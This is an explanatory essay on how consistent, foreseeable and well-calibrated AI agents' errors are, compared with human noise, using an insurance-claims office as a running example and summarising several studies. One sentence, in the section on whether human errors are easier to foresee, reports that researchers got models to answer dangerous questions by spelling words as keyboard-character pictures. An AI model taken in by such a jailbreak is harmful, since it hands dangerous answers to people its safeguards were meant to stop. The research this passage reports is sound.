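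A more important objection for the office is that models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole result. More mistakes alone wouldn't explain it. If an agent is equally likely to err on every claim, its error-incoherence is 1 − p, where p is its error rate, so it falls from 0.94 to 0.70 when the error rate rises from 6% to 30%. But hard questions might make a model's answers vary more for some other reason.

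Hägele and colleagues checked this by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each GPQA question's answers at the median length of reasoning, and each software task's attempts at the median number of actions. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both groups were about equally accurate. Differences in difficulty between questions can't account for this, because both groups contain the same questions.

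Accuracy stayed the same, which is possible even when error-incoherence rises. Suppose an agent's short attempts at 100 claims always fail on the same ten, while its long attempts fail a fifth of the time on each of 50 claims. Both make ten mistakes on average, but the error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.8 for the long ones.

The comparison still doesn't show that longer reasoning causes errors to scatter. Perhaps a short argument can support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can lead plausibly to any of them. An early wrong turn could also make an attempt longer and lead it to an unusual answer. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which is hard to explain if length itself causes the scatter. An unusually long attempt is probably best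 treated as a sign that another attempt might give a different answer, but it is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each agent attempted every task five times.

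Rabanser and colleagues took their tasks from two collections. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

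They measured whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails at a task with a score called outcome consistency:

`outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2s − 1)²`

Here, s is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent A from the insurance office would score 1. Agent B would score 0.77 over many runs.

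A mistake in the preprint's formula gave a score of 0 to every task on which the five runs were not unanimous. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* reports scores of 30% to 75% calculated with the faulty formula, so those figures show how often all five runs had the same outcome. With the corrected formula and newer models, scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* run from 0.55 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues consider this only modest consistency, and found that overall reliability improved little over 24 months while accuracy rose.

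The tracker's figures also give a rough estimate of error-incoherence, because (2s − 1)² equals 1 minus four times the variance. The top-ranked agent succeeded 74.6% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.83. Its average variance was therefore about 0.04 and its error 0.25, which makes its error-incoherence about 0.17. The same calculation gives between 0.06 and 0.25 for all 15 agents, or up to about 0.31 after correcting for the small number of runs. These low values mean that most of the failures were repeats. An agent that failed at random on a quarter of its attempts would have had an outcome consistency of only 0.25.

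This puts the tested agents closer to Agent A than to Agent B, and suggests that voting would remove fewer of their failures than an office might hope after hearing them called "inconsistent". But Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, which may have made the agents steadier than they would be in normal use. Their score also treats five different wrong answers to a question as the same outcome. Hägele and colleagues' measure doesn't, which may partly explain why the two studies give different impressions. This difference in scoring doesn't matter for a claim that the office can only approve or refuse, because only one wrong answer is possible.

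An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. On τ-bench, the agent on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page succeeded only 20.5% of the time but had an outcome consistency of 0.76, mainly because it kept failing the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, and they suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. Small models could also be consistent partly because they often fail the same tasks every time. As GAIA tasks got harder, some agents became more consistent and others less.

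The agents' methods varied between runs, as did their results. They tended to choose the same types of action but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used could change a lot. An office might therefore find it hard to budget for an agent, or to audit how it reached a decision, even if the decision never changed.

Rabanser and colleagues regard an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks as much easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, but this depends on whether someone can recognise those tasks beforehand. If nobody at the insurance office can pick out Agent A's 60 claims, and extra runs are cheap, Agent B is the better choice.

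### The same request in different words

Customers describe the same problem in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task five times, keeping its meaning but imitating real typing, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences. They divided the agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the original and capped the result at 1. On the tracker, these scores range from 0.76 to 0.96.

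Many agents coped better with faulty tools than with reworded questions. When Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults such as timeouts and server errors into a fifth of the agents' calls to tools and other services, most agents kept nearly all of their accuracy. Rewording hurt performance most on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a different web search and move further from the answer with each step. On τ-bench, where only a few actions are possible, rewording had little effect on most of the leading models.

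A ratio of accuracies can also miss some of the effect of rewording. If rewording makes an agent fail on ten claims it used to get right and succeed on ten it used to get wrong, the ratio is still 1.

Whether an error repeats depends on which parts of the input stay the same. Agent A might always refuse a claim that begins "someone drove into my parked car" but approve an otherwise identical claim that begins "my car was hit while parked". Two customers with the same loss would get different decisions, and the office could run the original file a hundred times without noticing. To find this kind of variation, the office has to change the wording and keep the facts the same.

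### Confidence calibration and discrimination

An agent could make its errors less troublesome by reporting how confident it is. That confidence can be good or bad in two ways.

Confidence calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and success rate. A well-calibrated agent that gives 200 answers, each with 80% confidence, gets about 160 right. To score calibration, Rabanser and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged the gaps with more weight on larger groups, and subtracted the result from 1.

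Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and an agent that assigned confidence at random would score 0.5.

An agent can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If Agent A reports 94% confidence on every claim, its calibration is perfect, but the handler can't tell which claims to check. Suppose it instead reports 70% on the 940 claims it gets right and 60% on the 60 it gets wrong. Its calibration score falls to 0.68, because its confidence is far too low on the first group and far too high on the second. But its discrimination is perfect, so the handler could find every mistake by checking only the 60 claims with the lower figure.

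Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker, with a success rate of 80%, scores 0.80 for calibration and 0.54 for discrimination, the latter little better than chance. The top-ranked agent for overall reliability scores 0.93 for calibration and 0.75 for discrimination.

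Calibration is probably the easier of the two to improve. A developer who knows only how often a model is wrong can train it to report lower confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that training after the initial learning phase has reduced overconfidence in this way. Rising accuracy could also have reduced it, even if agents got no better at judging their own work. An agent that always reports 85% confidence is 35 points too high if it succeeds half the time, but five points too high if it succeeds 80% of the time.

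Better discrimination requires information about the particular case. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench provides more of this information because the range of possible actions is small and the simulated customer's replies may show whether the task is going well. On GAIA, an agent that has found a wrong page on the open web may have no sign of the mistake.

Despite improving on τ-bench, most agents are still poor at spotting their failures there. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the answers in which an agent was most confident, most agents' accuracy on τ-bench rose no more than it would have with a random selection. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most agents had some ability to tell their successes from their failures, though that ability wasn't improving. The τ-bench results are based on few failures, since an agent with 80% accuracy fails the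 equivalent of only about five of the 26 tasks.

### How inconsistent people are

Kahneman defined noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should be identical" in an interview with Issues in Science and Technology (2022). An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several employees judge the same cases separately. Some of the best-known evidence of human inconsistency comes from insurance.

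In 2015, Kahneman gave a set of cases to 48 underwriters, who set policy prices, at a large insurance company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) explains that the audit compared two randomly chosen underwriters by dividing the difference between their prices by the average of the two. The company's executives expected a figure of around 10%.

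Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report the results in their book *Noise* (2021). *How noisy is your company?* (2021), in strategy+business, gives the median difference as 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay. Two adjusters who valued the same claim at $8,000 and $12,400 would differ by 43% of their average. The company's executives were not unusually optimistic. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much experts' judgements would vary, the median answer was again 10%.

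A noise audit is practical because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but for the same reason it can't detect a bias that everyone shares. If all the adjusters undervalue water damage by a third, they could still agree perfectly. Averaging their valuations would reduce any noise but not that bias, as Hägele and colleagues found when they averaged answers from o4-mini.

*Noise* distinguishes three sources of variation:

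- Level noise is a difference in people's averages, as when one adjuster is more generous than another on claims in general.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular cases. Two equally generous adjusters might disagree about which claims deserve the money.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person. Fingerprint examiners, for example, sometimes change their opinion when they see the same prints again weeks later.

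Kahneman and his co-authors had earlier argued that algorithms beat experts largely because they have no noise. *‘Noise’ is Costing Wall Street Billions* (The Acquirer's Multiple, 2016) quotes them as saying that a formula always returns the same output for the same input. That is true of the simple statistical formulas they had in mind, but not necessarily of an agent built on a language model. Rabanser and colleagues' agents varied between runs even with deliberate randomness switched off where possible, partly because busy servers can do the same calculation in slightly different ways.

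### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing the 43% difference between adjusters with an agent's outcome consistency of 0.83 doesn't show that the agent is steadier. The 43% is a gap in money between different people, while the 0.83 is based on whether repeated runs of one agent succeed or fail.

Running an agent twice on the same case is like asking one person to judge it twice. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony describes people giving different answers because they don't recognise a problem they have already seen. For the test to be fair, neither the person nor the agent should remember the first attempt. A fresh session is enough for an agent, but a claims handler may need several weeks and many other claims in between.

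Several people judging one case are more like several agents built on different models, or on one model with different instructions. Such agents may also share errors, so their agreement does not prove they are right.

Comparing a group of people with a single agent does make sense for one question, which is how much a customer's payment depends on chance. A customer who sends in a claim usually can't choose the adjuster, so the payment depends partly on who happens to pick up the file. If the office gives all its claims to one agent, the differences between adjusters disappear, and only the agent's own variation remains. But an agent that is wrongly strict about water damage will be strict with everybody, whereas some of the adjusters might have been generous.

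To compare the handler and the agent as individual decision-makers, the insurance office could have both judge the same 1,000 claims twice. Suppose the handler misjudges 100 claims each time and changes 80 decisions, while the agent misjudges 60 each time and changes 20. Dividing half the number of changed decisions by the number of mistakes in each round gives an error-incoherence of 0.40 for the handler and 0.17 for the agent. A larger share of the agent's error would therefore repeat, even though it makes fewer mistakes. The office should also give both of them reworded copies of some claims, because either may repeat a decision when the wording is the same but change it when the same accident is described differently.

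## Errors a partner can and cannot foresee

An agent can make the same mistake every time without anyone foreseeing it. Suppose Agent A's 60 mistakes all involve invoices from one brand of scanner, which leaves hidden characters in the file that garble the total. The agent fails on those claims in every run, but on the handler's screen they look like all the others. Another agent might make its mistakes on handwritten invoices, misreading a given one in some runs but not others. Its errors are less consistent than Agent A's but easier to foresee, because the handler can recognise handwriting at a glance.

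Whether an error is foreseeable also depends on the observer. A technician who opened the scanned files would probably soon notice what Agent A's failures have in common.

### The error boundary

A system's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. An agent can be wrong both when it approves a claim and when it refuses one, so this boundary differs from the line between approvals and refusals. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, identified two properties that affect how easily a person can learn where the boundary lies.

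The fewer conditions it takes to describe the boundary, the more parsimonious it is. "Handwritten invoices over $5,000" is more parsimonious than "handwritten invoices over $5,000, or typed invoices from abroad."

Stochasticity is how often the system succeeds inside the boundary or errs outside it. If the office's agent misjudges all 60 claims with handwritten invoices and no others, its boundary is not stochastic. If it misjudges 60 of 100 handwritten claims and none of the other 900, the handler can't be sure that it is wrong about any one handwritten claim, but can still trust it on the rest. If it misjudges 33 of the 100 and 27 of the 900, the handler can't fully trust it on either group.

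Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a boundary may be stochastic. The model may do worse on some unusual cases to do better overall. The outcome may be partly unpredictable. The person and the model may also have different information, so cases that differ for the model look identical to the person. The third reason applies to Agent A, whose errors look random to the handler even though the scanner determines them all.

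To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play a game. Objects of various shapes, colours and sizes came along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task themselves and could only learn to predict when Marvin was wrong. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which always produced the right label but earned nothing. With Marvin right 80% of the time, someone who accepted everything would break even on average.

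Most workers improved with practice, though not smoothly. One worker, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to override it on small red ones, then lost money on small blue ones, and seems to have realised only after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. Teams scored lower when Marvin failed on two separate combinations of features rather than one, and when the objects had more visible features. But adding a condition to a single combination raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific.

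Stochastic errors were harder to learn. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects inside the boundary and never outside it, workers still improved over time, although they were slower to trust Marvin where it was right. When it erred on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside, the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half. Some workers may have had little reason to try to learn in this version, because accepting a label outside the boundary earned an average of 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when there were no errors outside.

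Each version had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter to exclude people who weren't trying. They may also have removed some who tried and failed, which would make the boundaries look easier to learn than they were. This matters for the insurance office because an agent handling real claims is likely to make at least a few mistakes outside any category the handler has learned to distrust.

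### When a more accurate agent makes the team worse

A handler who has learned an agent's error boundary may have to learn it again when the supplier updates the agent. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts errors the old version would not have made.

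An experiment in the Marvin game tested this by raising Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 rounds. For some workers, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, and these teams' scores rose. For example, Marvin might fail on all blue squares before the update and only on small blue squares after it. For other workers, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before, and these teams did worse than teams whose Marvin never changed. Their performance eventually settled as they learned which objects Marvin now got wrong.

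Under these payoffs, an update could easily lower a worker's earnings. A worker who knew the boundary perfectly would earn $2.40 from 75 objects with the old Marvin and $2.55 with the new one. Accepting one wrong label cost 16 cents, more than the 15-cent gain. The update might have been worthwhile if it had improved accuracy more or if the penalty for mistakes had been smaller.

To measure how disruptive an update is, Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score:

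`C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right`

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors, but an update can score close to 1 and still make the team less accurate. Suppose the office's agent misjudges the 60 claims with handwritten invoices, so the handler decides those and, at the usual 10% error rate, gets six wrong. An update then reduces the agent's mistakes to 30, all on typed invoices. Unaware of the change, the handler continues to decide the handwritten claims and leaves the rest to the agent. The agent makes half as many mistakes as before, but the team's total rises from 6 to 36. The compatibility score is 910/940, or 0.97. The score counts all new errors equally, whether or not anyone is likely to catch them. Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular user, which considers only the cases that user trusts the system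 to handle.

Ordinary training doesn't produce compatible updates by itself. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data performed better overall, but their compatibility scores with the earlier models ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility. The first gains reduced performance only slightly, but further gains reduced it more. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues tailored the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and performance by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for some people.

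An office that rents an AI agent usually can't change how the supplier trains the language model behind it. But when a new version comes out, the office can run both the old and new versions on claims the auditor has already settled, and tell the handler which kinds of claim the new version gets wrong.

### Whether human errors are easier to foresee

People have had far longer to learn to anticipate each other's mistakes than AI's. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes are also easier to anticipate. They cluster at the edges of what a person knows, become more common when the person is tired or distracted, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus will probably answer several calculus questions wrongly and others with "I don't know." Schneier and Sanders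 say that a language model's errors seem random and are spread more evenly across subjects, and that its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

AI errors do seem to cluster, but often not along lines that people would recognise. Agent A and its scanner would be an example. Most of the failures in Rabanser and colleagues' tests were repeats on the same tasks, and in Arthur's experiment people also tended to get wrong the stories that the models got wrong.

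Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a short exam can test whether they understand it. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would, they could pass the exam and still fail to apply the concept.

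Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples and failed at about 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, produced lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

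The study is stronger evidence that a correct explanation was a poor guide to the tested models' other answers than that people don't have the same problem. Mancoridis and colleagues treat it as true by definition that a person who answers the key questions correctly can use the concept, but plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply. The models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, are old, and current ones may have much less trouble with rhyme.

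Tiredness makes human errors easier to foresee, and an office can plan breaks around it. But agents can also do worse in long tasks, as Zhao's models did. A colleague can see when a handler is exhausted, but an agent shows no outward sign of having worked through a long session. Software could easily display how long the session has been running.

Newer agents' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate than older agents' was, but it is still a weak guide to which answers are wrong. People aren't always good at foreseeing human error either. In the insurance company's noise audit, executives expected far less disagreement between underwriters than the audit found.

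Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some strange AI behaviour has human parallels. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change the result of an opinion poll. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people often give the first answer that comes to mind. Other failures have no human parallel. Researchers got models to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of keyboard characters, a trick that would not fool a person.

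They propose that developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, or that people could design checks for the mistakes models make now, such as asking the same question several times in different words. The first remedy has a drawback for a mixed team, because an agent that makes mistakes in the same places as its handler is less useful as a second opinion.

### What people infer from one answer

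A handler can't watch everything an agent does, so they have to predict its errors by generalising from the work they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern of these inferences the human generalisation function. It describes how seeing a model answer one question correctly or incorrectly changes someone's belief about whether it will answer another correctly. People make similar inferences about each other. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, you might expect a friend who is fussy about grammar to be good at constructing sentences.

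Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 types of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers changed estimates more often than right ones. A program trained on the responses predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

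These inferences can make a stronger model less useful. Suppose an office has 100 questions in arithmetic, 100 in single-variable calculus and 100 in multivariable calculus. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The stronger one can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Someone who tries the weaker model soon learns to use it only for arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. Someone who sees the stronger model solve a multivariable problem assumes it can do all three, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

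Whether this is worse depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each right answer adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts c, the weaker model scores 100 and the stronger one 200 − 100c. The stronger model is therefore worse whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That condition would easily hold at the insurance office, where a wrong decision costs $200 and a quick read by the handler costs only $6.

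The evidence that this happened with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models, all now outdated, on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers. When right and wrong answers were weighted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a cautious user who would rely on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 scored worst, but the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392.

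At the cautious setting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model then got wrong. For all eight models, that confidence averaged a little over 60%. A user who required 99% confidence before relying on the model wouldn't have relied on it at 60%, but that 60% still counts against the model in the score. The score is therefore evidence that people slightly overestimated GPT-4 where it was weak, not that cautious users would have been harmed more by using it.

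Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people project human difficulty onto AI, expecting it to find hard what they find hard. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. Its success on a problem was unrelated to how difficult people found it. Participants predicting its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems people found harder, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers. Participants also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

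Experience didn't fully correct this assumption. In a second experiment, 117 participants each made 60 choices between giving a problem to the AI and giving it to a person, and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy, and 34% gave the AI everything. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

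The researchers chose the problems to make over-use of the AI as likely as possible, so the percentages may not apply to other work. Mistakes about when to use the AI also had a fairly small effect on the number of right answers. Over ten problems of each kind, the best policy would produce 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

People also carry their expectations from one kind of work to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. A participant whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. This carry-over can be reasonable, because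 a person who doesn't know how closely two tasks are related has some reason to treat success at one as weak evidence about the other. But it could lead a handler to trust an agent's work on water damage because it has been sorting the post well.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. Suppose a handler expects an agent to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen it judge eight out of ten claims correctly. The agent then gets five of the next ten right. Under Bayes' rule, the handler should combine the two sets, which gives 13 right out of 20, or 65%. A handler who moves only half as far would still expect 72.5%. Such a handler would take longer to notice that an update had changed the agent's error boundary.

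### Jaggedness

A system is jagged if it fails at tasks people find easy while succeeding at tasks people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA exam but couldn't count the r's in "strawberry". They also cite a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which highly trained consultants with access to GPT-4 became less productive overall when they misjudged whether a task was within the model's abilities. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the tasks it failed may be routine for current agents, but the consultants evidently couldn't predict from their expertise in the work where the model would fail.

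In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether jaggedness discourages people from relying on an AI tool. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the other half.

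Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. They would write the description themselves and receive $0.50 if the tool succeeded. A random draw set the price, and they paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so their best strategy was to bid what they thought using the tool was worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. The average bid fell by 6 cents, while that person's bid would have fallen by 20. Participants may again have updated too little, although they may also have doubted their ability to write a good description.

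Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more than errors on hard ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate was imprecise, so the data don't rule out an extra penalty of about 3 cents for easy errors, which is similar to the effect of two more errors.

The averages also can't show whether people learned to predict the tool's failures. The new diagrams included two easier ones, four of medium difficulty and two harder ones. A participant who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams should bid low on those and high on the hard ones, and one who had learned that it failed on hard diagrams should do the reverse. Their average bids could be identical, as they would be if neither had noticed a pattern.

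Dreyfuss and Raux found that people judged a chatbot more harshly for strange errors than for understandable ones. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a bizarre one. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally unhelpful. Participants who saw the bizarre kind lowered their estimate of Dewey's performance by 80% more than those who saw the understandable kind, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group.

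Anthis and colleagues suggest a distinction between alignment and clarity that might reconcile the two results. They define alignment as how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected, and clarity as how certain the user is about that pattern. A calculator is nothing like a person, since it excels at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but everyone knows what it can do and relies on it without hesitation. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because a user whose expectations are roughly right needs fewer examples. Clarity can also come from experience, or from the pattern being obvious.

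In the diagram experiment, the error pattern was fairly obvious because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty and the errors came at one end. Parents who saw Dewey confuse car seats with baby food had no such pattern to learn. The explanation is plausible, but Anthis and colleagues proposed it after seeing their results and didn't measure how clear the error patterns were. They suggest testing it with errors that depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. Agent A's scanner problem would be a good example of such an error.

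The two studies may also disagree less than their main results suggest. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants how useful they expected AI to be, rather than how much they would bid, errors on easy diagrams lowered expectations more than errors on hard ones. In the version with five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less when the errors were on easy diagrams. This second result is exploratory and needs replication, but it suggests that jaggedness may matter more to newcomers.

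### Telling people where the AI errs

Telling people about an error boundary might help if they are slow to work it out themselves. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, asked 272 people to use details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. Participants made ten practice judgements and 40 that counted, and learned after each one whether they had been right.

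| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without advice, getting about one or two more answers right out of 40. Knowing the overall accuracy helped little, presumably because it didn't let participants tell a good prediction from a bad one.

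Behzad and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict the AI's mistakes and used it to calculate the AI's accuracy on similar people. The tree had 517 nodes and was right only 66% of the time, so the error boundary was neither simple nor easy to predict. They thought the full tree would overwhelm participants, so they showed a single percentage for each case.

Behzad and colleagues also chose the cases so that the figure shown for the AI's confidence or accuracy was sometimes misleading. Of the AI's eight wrong predictions, half came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who also saw a figure followed the AI's mistakes less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high. A warning system that misses some kinds of error can therefore make those errors harder for a person to catch. How much such a system helps overall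 depends on how often it is wrong, which the researchers fixed in advance.

A percentage attached to each case also differs from a rule that a person can remember, such as "the agent misreads handwritten invoices". Workers in the Marvin game learned such rules by losing money. If an office told its handlers the rule at the outset, they would probably avoid some of those losses, although the rule may no longer hold after the next update.

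## When different errors make a better team

Knowing where an agent makes mistakes is useful only if someone else gets those cases right. A team achieves complementarity when it does better than its best member would alone. In the insurance office, the agent makes 60 mistakes and the handler makes 100, so together they have to make fewer than 60.

If a team always chooses one of its two partners' answers, it can outperform the better partner only if the partners make different errors. Even then, someone has to choose the right answer when they disagree.

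### Counting the disagreements

Suppose the errors are independent, so the handler is wrong on 10% of claims whether or not the agent is wrong. Then both are wrong on 6 claims, only the handler is wrong on 94, and only the agent is wrong on 54. They disagree on the 148 claims where only one of them is wrong, and both are right on the other 846.

If the office always chose the right answer on the 148, it would make only 6 mistakes. If it tossed a coin, it would make 80, the average of the partners' totals. If it always took the agent's answer, it would get 94 of the 148 right and make 60 mistakes, the same as the agent alone. The team therefore beats the agent only if it gets more than 94 of the 148 right.

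The more the errors overlap, the harder this becomes. Error correlation measures the overlap beyond what chance would produce:

`ρ = (b − e₁ × e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))`

Here, e₁ and e₂ are the partners' error rates (0.10 and 0.06), and b is the share of claims that both get wrong.

| Claims both get wrong | Error correlation | Disagreements | Number to settle correctly to beat the agent | Fewest possible mistakes |
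|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 160 | more than 100 (63%) | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 148 | more than 94 (64%) | 6 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 100 | more than 70 (70%) | 30 |
| 50 | 0.62 | 60 | more than 50 (83%) | 50 |
| 60 | 0.76 | 40 | more than 40 (impossible) | 60 |

In the last row, the agent's 60 errors are all among the handler's 100, so the agent is right whenever they disagree. That means no rule for choosing between their answers can beat the agent alone. The correlation is only 0.76 because partners who make different numbers of mistakes can't have perfectly correlated errors.

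### Knowing which partner is right

Stated confidence is a useful guide to who is right only if it has good discrimination, meaning that it tends to be lower when the answer is wrong. Suppose the office passes the agent's 150 least confident claims to the handler and lets the agent decide the other 850. If the 150 include 50 of the agent's 60 mistakes, the agent makes 10 mistakes on the rest and the handler, at the usual 10% error rate, makes 15, for a total of 25. If the agent's confidence is no better than random, the 150 include only about 9 of its mistakes. The agent then makes about 51 mistakes and the handler 15, for a total of about 66, which is more than the 60 the agent would make alone.

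*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* derives formal versions of both requirements. Unless the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold, no rule that uses their answers and confidence can make the team beat its better member. Below that threshold, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of the difference between the partners' discrimination, so a partner who can tell when it is likely to be wrong can be worth more than a slightly more accurate one who can't.

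The theorems assume two possible answers, reasonably calibrated confidence, and signals that follow bell curves of equal width. They don't cover partners who talk a case through and reach an answer neither had before. The simple threshold formula holds only for partners who are about equally accurate and barely better than chance, where the threshold roughly equals their accuracy. For the handler and the agent, the formula gives a threshold of about 8, which is meaningless because a correlation can't exceed 1. The paper's remarks about accurate partners also conflict. According to the paper, the threshold is 0.8 for partners who are right 80% of the time, but near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors.

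The office can count disagreements instead of using the formula. The paper's impossibility proof compares a team with the policy of always picking the more accurate partner, which is also where the figure of 94 out of 148 comes from.

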